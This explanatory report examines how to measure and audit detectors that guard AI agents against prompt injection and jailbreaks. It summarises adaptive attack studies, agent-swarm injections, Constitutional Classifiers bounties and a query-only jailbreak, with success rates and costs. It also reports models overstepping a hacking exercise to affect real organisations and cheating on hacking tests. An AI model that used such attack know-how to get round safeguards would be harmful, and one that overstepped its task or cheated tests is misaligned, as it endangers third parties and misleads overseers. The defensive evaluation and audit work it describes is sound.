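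The scanners also disagree about which skills are dangerous. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five of them on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh. The scanners flagged 8,402 skills in total, but 6,032 of these were each flagged by only one scanner. Many of the flags may be mistakes. Yang and colleagues describe a harmless phone-call skill that a detector blocked because it sent its password-like key to the company that had issued it, which is the normal way to log in to such services.

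In detectors that used a language model, between 64% and 90% of misses happened because the detector identified the malicious behavior but then rated the danger too low or dismissed it. A vendor that counted every finding as a detection could therefore report a much better score than one that counted only blocked skills.

Changing the language model inside a detector can also change its results. On one set of real malicious skills, AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4. Even with the same model, its verdict on 64% of those skills changed at least once in three runs. Its overall F1 varied much less because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. An average score can therefore hide that a user might get a different answer by scanning the same skill again.

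### When benchmark scores are still useful

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a score need not predict the exact miss rate. It may be enough for better products to score higher and for a high-scoring detector to stop the simple attacks that make up much of real traffic.

Both claims have some support. Skill-vetter ranked above the detectors that marketplaces use in an independent benchmark, and it came first again in the test by Yang and colleagues, which drew on more datasets but included some of the same data. The detectors that Biswas tested missed only 1% to 14% of jailbreak prompts, which were close to what their developers had built them to catch. If 80 of the retailer's 100 fraudulent emails are copies of known attacks, a detector that catches 99% of these and only half of the rest still stops about 89.

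A ranking is most likely to hold when the test and the deployment involve the same attack types and tools, and when the products have similar false alarm rates. Abbasi and colleagues found no detectable change in their detectors' performance on new tasks that used familiar tools. But when about half the tools were unfamiliar, the simplest detector did as well as the more complex ones, and when more were unfamiliar, it did better. Qwen3Guard-8B ranked first on Young's public prompts but fifth of nine on the new ones.

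A retailer can't work out how high to set its refund limit from a ranking of detectors, even a correct one. The best combination in the skill study, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, missed 7% of malicious skills in the main test but about 71% on a benchmark that Yang and colleagues had kept aside. It might still be the best product available for both. But by the earlier arithmetic, a deployer with a 7% miss rate could raise the amount at stake about fourteenfold before losing more than it did without a detector, while one with a 71% miss rate could raise it by only 40%.

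### What a usable score must include

Before using a score to set an agent's permissions, a deployer should get the following from the vendor or measure it:

- The miss rate and false alarm rate at the same threshold, which should be the one the deployer will use.
- The number of attacks and harmless cases in the test, with a confidence interval for each rate.
- A separate miss rate for each kind of attack the deployer expects.
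- The source and date of the test cases, whether the developer trained or tuned the detector on similar ones, and its results on sources the developer never used.
- The number of real and false alarms to expect each day. Since nobody knows the prevalence exactly, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends calculating precision for a plausible range.
- What the tester counted as catching an attack, such as blocking it, warning a user or writing an entry in a log.
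- The exact version of the detector and any language model inside it, and how often repeated runs give different verdicts.
- Whether the attackers in the test could adapt to the detector, and how many tries they had.

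## Testing a detector against an attacker who adapts

Static tests leave out the attacker who changes a failed attack and tries again. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured how much this matters for two small language models defended against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce something its developer forbids. They first tested each defense once on 300 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Then they gave another language model ten tries at each of the same goals and let it read every reply. The table shows the share of goals the attacker achieved.

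| Defense | Qwen, fixed test | Qwen, ten tries | Llama, fixed test | Llama, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The self-reminder and spotlighting add instructions to the prompt. The layered defense uses both and adds a detector, in which the model checks its own answer for harm before releasing it. This defense did best in every column, but on Qwen the success rate of attacks against it rose from about one in ten to almost one in two.

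The fixed test was also a poor guide to choosing a defense. On Llama, it showed no real difference between spotlighting and the self-reminder, but spotlighting let through almost twice as many attacks as the self-reminder when the attacker had ten tries.

Most of the increase in failures on Qwen came from letting the attacker try again. In a sample of 100 goals, the layered defense failed on 11 in the fixed test and on 48 against the full attacker. When Bayoumi and colleagues hid the replies and told the attacker only that each attempt had failed, it still succeeded on 41. A deployer therefore gains little by making refusals less informative, at least with models of this size.

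### Earlier failures with images

Image recognition researchers had already faced this problem. They found that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and many proposed defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how variants of simple, known attacks repeatedly broke defenses published at leading conferences. It cites work by Anish Athalye and others in 2018 and by Florian Tramèr and others in 2020, who tailored attacks to the defenses they tested. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner also bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images.

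One approach did give lasting protection. Some developers generated new attacks against the model throughout its training instead of using a fixed set, and the resulting models resisted the kinds of attack used in training.

Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language-model defenses are now worse than tests of image defenses were a decade ago. Many researchers reuse old lists of attack prompts or run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defense. Good tests are also harder to run. A program that used little computing power could break most image defenses better than any person, but skilled people still often outperform programs at attacking language models.

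### Twelve defenses and a determined attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defenses reported attack success rates near zero. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack method that seemed most likely to work, adapted it to the defense and ran it with plenty of computing time. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They checked the automated successes by hand, because an automated attack can exploit errors in the scoring software without breaking the defense.

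Most of the 12 defenses failed more than 90% of the time. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario they were given.

Of the 12 defenses, three add instructions to the prompt, three retrain the model, and six are detectors. Four of the detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. The other two, MELON and Data Sentinel, look for signs that an input has changed the model's behavior, using a check the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel was tested separately and failed in every case. The table gives results for the other five detectors when they protected an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The automated attacker had up to 800 tries at each of 80 scenarios.

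| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack, which could mislead a deployer who saw only the first column into thinking either one had solved the problem. The detectors raised the median number of tries an attacker needed from 13 to between 20 and 46, counting only the scenarios where the attack eventually worked. But 46 tries is still very few for a program, and PIGuard, the most resistant of the five, also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

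The attack's success rate also depends on the model behind the detector. With GPT-5 Mini in place of Gemini, the same attack succeeded 75% of the time with no detector, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

People and the program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. Together, the participants broke all 29. The best individual who tried them all broke 75%, and the program broke 69%. Yet most of the participants' submissions failed. Between 0% and 2.4% of submissions got past MELON, depending on the model (after rounding). Those rates alone would make MELON look excellent.

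### Success as a curve

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The earlier estimate that 22 tries would probably produce a fraudulent refund used this formula. The table applies it to better detectors.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
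| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |

A detector that stops 99% of single tries will probably fail against somebody willing to make 100. An attack success rate means little without the number of tries, so testers should report a curve, such as the success rates after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries. Two detectors' curves can also cross. On Llama, spotlighting did slightly better than the self-reminder in the fixed test but much worse after ten tries.

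Real tries aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's success. It overestimates when some goals are much harder than others. Suppose a detector has a weakness that affects a tenth of attack goals. Each try has a 10% chance of working on those goals and no chance on the rest. The average chance per try is 1%, but after 100 tries at each goal the attacker has achieved only about 10% of the goals, not the 63% given by the formula. As long as the chance for each goal stays constant from try to try, differences in difficulty can only make the true figure lower than the formula's.

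The results for Qwen show this effect. With no defense, 34% of attacks in the fixed test succeeded, which would imply a 98% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. The attacker reached 74%. For the layered defense, the same calculation gives 64%, and the attacker reached 45%. These comparisons are rough because the attacker wrote its own prompts, so its first try did not match the fixed test exactly.

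The formula underestimates an attacker's chance of success if the attacker learns from each try. If the chance of success on a single try starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each try, the attacker has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

### A swarm of attacking agents

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives two points on such a curve for each of seven models. This Google DeepMind study tests the models' own resistance to prompt injection. The researchers switched off the detectors that normally surround Gemini models, so the results do not show how well any detector works.

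The attacker was a team of 16 AI agents that shared what they learned and together had 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. In each scenario, they tried to make a model take an action unrelated to its task, such as recording somebody's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the agents had 150 tries and 66% when they had all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 34% at 150 tries and 10% at 320. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, resisted 1% at 320 tries.

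The formula for independent tries works very well for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model resists 34% of attacks at 150 tries, so the formula predicts that it will resist 10% at 320, which matches the measured figure. For Gemini 4 Argon, the formula predicts 74% resistance, somewhat higher than the actual 66%.

In one comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of attacks at 150 tries when the agents attacking it had no record of what had worked before. It resisted only 5% when the agents could build up such a record from one scenario to the next, as real attackers do.

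A stronger attacker can make an old result obsolete. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack at 150 tries when the attacking agents ran on three older Gemini models, and its resistance fell to 87% only when they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself. Replaying old attacks would not have revealed this weakness. Kurakin and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public competition between human attackers worked against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

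The researchers chose harmless actions so that a model could not resist simply by recognising danger. Models may do better when the attacker wants something obviously harmful. In a small side test on other scenarios, a weaker attacker succeeded within 25 tries in 6 of 80 cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its outside protections switched on.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest evidence that detectors can withstand determined attackers comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic built them to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and trained them on examples generated from written rules about what to allow.

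In the first test described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first-generation system reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% while refusing an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

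Anthropic then challenged the public to break the system in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 chat interactions from 339 participants. Four teams got past all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline universal jailbreak, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

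Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the first test counted only universal jailbreaks, because a method that gets answers to only some of the questions also exposes a gap. How much these partial jailbreaks matter depends on the deployer. It makes sense to worry most about universal jailbreaks when the attacker is trying to build a weapon and may need reliable answers to many questions, but a jailbreak that works once is enough to get a fraudulent refund from the retailer.

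*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next version. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk jailbreak, defined as one that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

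This result is far better than that of any of the 12 defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and the false alarm rate is low enough for ordinary use. Attackers who get past such classifiers may also get worse answers. One attack on the earlier version reduced the protected model's score on a hard science test from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%.

The one high-risk jailbreak took its finder 30 hours, and anyone with a working method can reuse it, so the results do not show that an attacker has only a 1 in 198,000 chance of success. The evidence that the new version is more robust than the old one is also weak. Attackers had found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the old version. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

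Participants in a bounty may find nothing because the bounty attracted the wrong attackers. Cunningham and colleagues also tested an intermediate version, and participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. Experts outside the bounty program did find some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic used similar classifiers to protect Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, against misuse for cyberattacks. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that about 100,000 attempts in a bounty, over an estimated 1,000 hours, produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks and no universal one. Anthropic's own automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic said it had seen no successes on more realistic ones.

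Within days of the release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass did little harm because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers one known attack, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would stop the next one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

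People can also disagree about what counts as a break. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected another researcher's public claim to have beaten Fable 5, saying that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only public information. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale for rating a jailbreak's severity, based on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find.

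Fable 5's resistance to attack came with more false alarms. Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the new cybersecurity classifier flags more routine coding work than the old one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. An update in August cut these diversions by about 85%. A general-purpose assistant is still useful if it diverts most biology queries for two months, but the retailer's agent exists to handle refunds, so it can't treat every email about refunds as suspect.

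### Do adaptive tests give attackers too much?

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that beat Constitutional Classifiers. The attacker saw only whether the system had blocked each request. After about 660,000 queries costing $330, the attack raised the average score on a set of harmful biology questions from 0% to 25.5%, and extra prompting raised it to 68%. A similar effort, with 800,000 queries costing $210, beat the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.

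The institute used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. It acknowledges that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account closed, and that the attack took months to develop. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The automated attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* also had the unusual advantages of access to each detector's confidence score and freedom to keep trying without being blocked. A deployer could reasonably object that few criminals work under such conditions.

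Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers have long assumed a capable attacker who knows how the defense works, because a defense that relies on secrecy may fail once someone learns how it works. They do not consider a defense secure if an attacker can break it in a day on a cluster of rented processors. That is a good standard for judging whether a detector is robust in principle, but the retailer also needs to know what an attack costs, which their study did not set out to measure.

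Inside information seems to help attackers less than the objection suggests. The automated attack beat MELON 76% of the time on one model without knowing how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. On Qwen, hiding the replies from the attacker made only a small difference. The institute's attacker got a single yes or no for each query.

Bans and rate limits matter more, but mainly for detectors already hard to beat. Suppose a company closes an account after 100 flagged requests and allows each account 1,000 requests a day. A 660,000-query attack would take one account 660 days even if nobody banned it. If most of the queries triggered a flag, the attacker would need thousands of accounts, and the company would probably notice. If an attack needs only 46 tries, one account could finish it in a day. The institute recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests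 because improving the classifier alone may not stop its attack.

Attackers can avoid these limits if they can practice on their own copy of the detector, and only one of the four filters in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Model Armor, is proprietary. Practicing on a different system helps less. Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and tried each once on Llama behind the same defense, and only 7% worked. So an attacker who doesn't know which model and detector the retailer uses may still have to make many visible attempts.

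The best-protected systems have become harder to break. In a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK institute reported that the time needed to break some models had grown from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, though the institute still broke every system it tested. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes, so a deployer should not assume that a vendor's success against weapons questions extends to fraud.

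Whether a higher cost deters attackers depends on what a successful attack is worth. Nobody would spend $330 on queries to steal one $50 refund. A single $500 refund would cover that cost, and the attacker could keep using the method until the retailer noticed. A retailer that raises its refund limit should therefore test the detector again with a larger attack budget.

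## What an independent audit should measure

A retailer could run these tests on its own detector, but it would want a good result, as TSA's airport staff presumably did when they tested their own checkpoints. In an independent audit, neither the vendor nor the deployer controls the people who design, run and report the test. Whoever commissions the audit should settle the auditors' terms first, because good measurements are of little use if the auditors have a reason to skew them. The audit should also test the whole system with all its safeguards running, since separate scores do not show what several detectors stop together.

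### Decide who chooses and pays the auditors

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The rules let the regulator disqualify an auditor for false reports and barred any firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and they paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. That was probably too little to cover the measurements, and some auditors apparently never took them.

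Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the terms for a random half of 473 plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant, typically about ten days later.
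- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old terms, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often by a small margin. Auditors on the new terms were 80% less likely to file such a reading. The gap was especially wide for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors on the old terms reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% actually did.

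Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new ones, which suggests that the terms made the difference. The plants also cut their pollution, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat readings, for example, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. AI auditors may care more about their public reputation than small pollution laboratories do, but auditors chosen by the AI companies they audit face the same temptation to please the client.

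### Set terms for pay, access and publication

An insurer or trade association could run a similar scheme for AI detectors. Vendors and deployers would pay into a fund that would assign auditors, pay them a flat fee and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. A retailer acting alone can copy parts of this by paying the full fee in advance and hiring the second team itself. A bonus for each successful attack would encourage auditors to try harder but also to exaggerate, so the second team should check the successes before anyone pays the bonus.

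An unpaid auditor is not necessarily independent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). It could test the model for 10 business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

Anthropic has since offered better terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish the results of its risk assessments. It also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR discloses the social ties. The new terms deal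 with pay and access, but Anthropic still picks its evaluators, whereas random assignment in Gujarat kept audited firms from picking theirs.

The contract should let auditors publish their main results without anyone's approval. A vendor can reasonably ask them to leave out details that would help attackers, but the auditors should be free to disclose that request and say whether their conclusions depend on the missing material. METR had this freedom in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative and includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that they cannot fully check the conclusions.

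Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because outsiders who see only a verdict can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

### Measure what attackers achieve and what it costs them

Auditors should report the attack success rate for attackers with different budgets and levels of access. The invented results below are for attempts to get a fraudulent refund.

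| Attacker | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customer with an ordinary account | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Attacker who has practiced on a copy of the detector | 4% | 20% | 45% |
| Insider who can see the detector's scores | 6% | 35% | 80% |

A vendor free to quote any figure from this table would advertise the 1%. If the contract fixes the rows and columns in advance and requires auditors to publish every result, the vendor cannot hide the 45%. The largest budget should match what a real attacker would spend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that raising the limit on computing power in its tests of AI agents changes the abilities it measures, so a small budget can make attackers seem weaker than they are.

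The same audit should measure false alarms on a random sample of the deployer's recent traffic, with the threshold at its everyday setting, as in the attack test. Otherwise a vendor could lower the threshold to catch more attacks and then raise it to reduce false alarms. People have to read the flagged cases, because some will be real attacks. If they find 30 false alarms among 3,000 harmless emails, the false alarm rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 1.4%.

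An average can also hide the worst result. Suppose 50 attacks on the retailer succeed. In 49, the agent gives away a $20 voucher, and in the other it sends the attacker the customer database. The average loss may look small if the retailer counts only the money paid out, so auditors should report the worst harm they caused and how many tries it took. They should agree on a severity scale with the retailer before testing, so that nobody can later reclassify a leaked database as minor. The worst harm they find is only a minimum, because they might have found something worse with more testing.

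Auditors should also record the tries, working hours and money it took to first achieve each goal. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports, for example, that AISI's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Effort is harder to manipulate than a success rate, because adding hundreds of hopeless attacks to the test lowers the success rate without making the first working attack harder to find. Auditors should also report the goals they never achieved, as "more than 40 hours" or whatever the limit was, because leaving them out would make the system look weaker than it is. The recorded effort applies only to the first attacker, since others can reuse the method.

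The time between an attack and a human response shows how useful the alerts are. Auditors should measure it from when they send the first attack until someone at the company stops the attack, for example by freezing refunds. If an attacker can collect a $500 refund every ten minutes, a response after half an hour limits the loss to about $1,500, while a response after eight hours allows $24,000. A company could make its average response time look better by leaving out attacks that nobody noticed. Auditors can prevent this by reporting the share of all attacks that staff stopped within, say, an hour.

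Finally, an audit should measure how these results change when the vendor updates the detector or the deployer changes the agent. In each retest, auditors should replay the attacks that worked before and use the original budget again to look for new ones, in case the vendor has only trained the detector to recognise the old ones. They should also remeasure false alarms, because a vendor can stop almost any attack by blocking more of everything.

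### Test the live system without warning

Auditors should contact the refund agent as customers do, through the ordinary support address, and let the usual software and staff handle the messages. A vendor's demonstration system may run a different version or have better connections between its parts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Regular test attacks on a live service can help find such gaps sooner.

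In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits with plants in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. The repeat readings came without warning. The retailer's vendor and security team should likewise not know about the test, though a lawyer and one senior manager who can stop it might. Auditors should spread their attacks over several weeks and use accounts that resemble those of ordinary customers.

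Auditors should write new attacks after the vendor delivers the version they will test, and reserve some for the retest.

For each attack, the auditors need a record of the exact model, detector, threshold, instructions and tools that handled it. The retailer can extract these from its logs afterward without alerting the vendor. If an update arrived partway through the audit, the results from before and after it should be reported separately. Auditors can then ask the vendor written questions about anything the logs don't show. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

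An audit is harder to keep covert when the audited system is an AI model, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this problem among the limitations of its own assessment.

Tests can also do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. Auditors of the refund agent should attack only from accounts they control, return any money they receive, and agree on a way to stop the test immediately. They should also check that a successful attack would expose only invented customer records, which may mean planting some in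 the live database.

### Fix the statistics before the first attack

Auditors and their client should write down in advance which results they will exclude. They can reasonably drop an email that never arrived because of a network fault, since that decision does not depend on whether the attack worked. If they wait until afterward to drop attacks that seem unrealistic, the outcome can influence their choice. Suppose 15 of 300 attacks succeed, a rate of 5%. If the vendor persuades the auditors to discard ten of the successes, the rate falls to 1.7%.

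An audit also needs a rule for how to treat missing data. METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey for being small, and one answer can matter more in a small survey.

The plan should include the number of tries, or at least the rule for stopping. Auditors who can stop whenever they like may stop after a lucky run. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps a test going while the results are uncertain and stops it once they are precise or stable enough.

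Every rate needs a confidence interval. For 15 successes in 300 tries, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 8%. When no attack succeeds, the usual shortcut for an interval gives a misleading range of 0% to 0%, but there is a simple way to find the upper limit. If each try has a chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

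upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 tries without a success, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%, or 3 divided by 300. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. If the true rate were higher than 1%, 300 failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

| Tries, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
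| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A deployer can use the bound to decide how large a test it needs. By the earlier arithmetic, a retailer that wants to raise its refund limit twentyfold needs a miss rate of at most 5%. If each attacker tries only once, 60 clean tries would support that. But attackers may try again, and even 300 clean tries would not rule out a 1% success rate, at which an attacker with 100 tries will probably get through.

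The bound covers only attacks like the ones in the test. It holds only if the auditors drew their attempts at random from all the attacks they want to make a claim about, and nobody has a list of every attack that criminals might use. If all 300 emails were in English, the result gives no limit on the success rate of attacks in French. If the 300 emails are 30 versions each of ten methods, and versions of the same method tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 300. Even if all ten methods failed, the success rate for other methods of the same sort could still be as high as about 26%.

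Adaptive attacks also break the assumption of independence, because each try depends on the last. Auditors can deal with this by counting a whole campaign of, say, 100 tries at one goal as a single observation. If 30 campaigns all failed, auditors could conclude that such a campaign succeeds at most about 10% of the time. This is a weaker statement than "no successes in 3,000 tries", but it is closer to what the retailer needs to know.

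Finally, someone has to check the grader, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. If a grader overlooks one success in five, the upper bound on the attack success rate after 300 apparent failures rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Two people should independently review every recorded success and a random sample of the failures. Reading the records can also show whether a success reflects what the test was meant to measure. AISI found AI models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, and a program that checked only for the right answer could have counted some of that cheating as skill.

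### How outside evaluators worked in 2026

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. In their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), they agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They inferred from examples Anthropic had left out of its public report that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

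METR agreed with Anthropic mainly for a reason that will disappear as models become more capable. A deployer who heard only that they agreed could easily mistake this for an endorsement of the safeguards. Anyone who relied on the public report would also have overestimated the monitoring, and only reviewers who had seen the private version could correct that.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked entirely from Anthropic's internal report and ran no attacks of their own. The company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. By the standards set out above, this was a document review, and it cannot establish how often the monitoring would miss an attack.

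METR's other 2026 reviews of Anthropic also combined agreement with criticism. In May it accepted that the risk from automated research was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. In November it agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). These findings count against the idea that METR says whatever its host wants, but they do not answer Gyges's point about authority, because Anthropic has not yet had to accept a finding that would stop a product.

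AISI comes closer to auditing safeguards, because it attacks them. AISI says it found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, when it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test protections against biological misuse. In July 2026 it also published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of leading AI companies. AISI arranges these tests with the developers, so they measure how well the technology resists attack better than they measure how quickly unsuspecting staff would respond.

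Outside scrutiny can also help a company find problems itself. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached real computer systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff gathering material for METR then discovered a set of records the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

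Standards are still at an early stage. In February 2025, AISI proposed principles for evaluating safeguards, and that May it published an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. An international network of evaluation bodies met in Seoul in 2026 to continue outlining best practice, but open questions remained. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic has signed, commits companies to work with external auditors or evaluators. For now, a retailer has no widely accepted certificate to ask for, so it will have to write the measurements into its own contract.

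### Objections about secrecy and cost

Companies have good reasons to keep some audit material secret. Other attackers can reuse the text of a successful attack, and details of a detector's design may help competitors. But auditors can publish an attack's success rate, budget and confidence interval while revealing very little of either. They can give the attacks themselves only to the people who must repair the weakness. Secrecy becomes dangerous when it keeps findings from those people, as DHS's restrictions apparently did with its finding about shoe scanners.

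Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An auditor should therefore receive no more secret material than the test requires and delete it afterward. This risk is also a reason to choose an auditor with good security, and perhaps to run the most sensitive tests on the vendor's own machines.

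Publishing a poor result could attract attackers before the detector is fixed. A short delay solves most of this problem if the contract sets the publication date in advance. An unlimited delay would leave the detector's other customers relying on a score the vendor knows is wrong.

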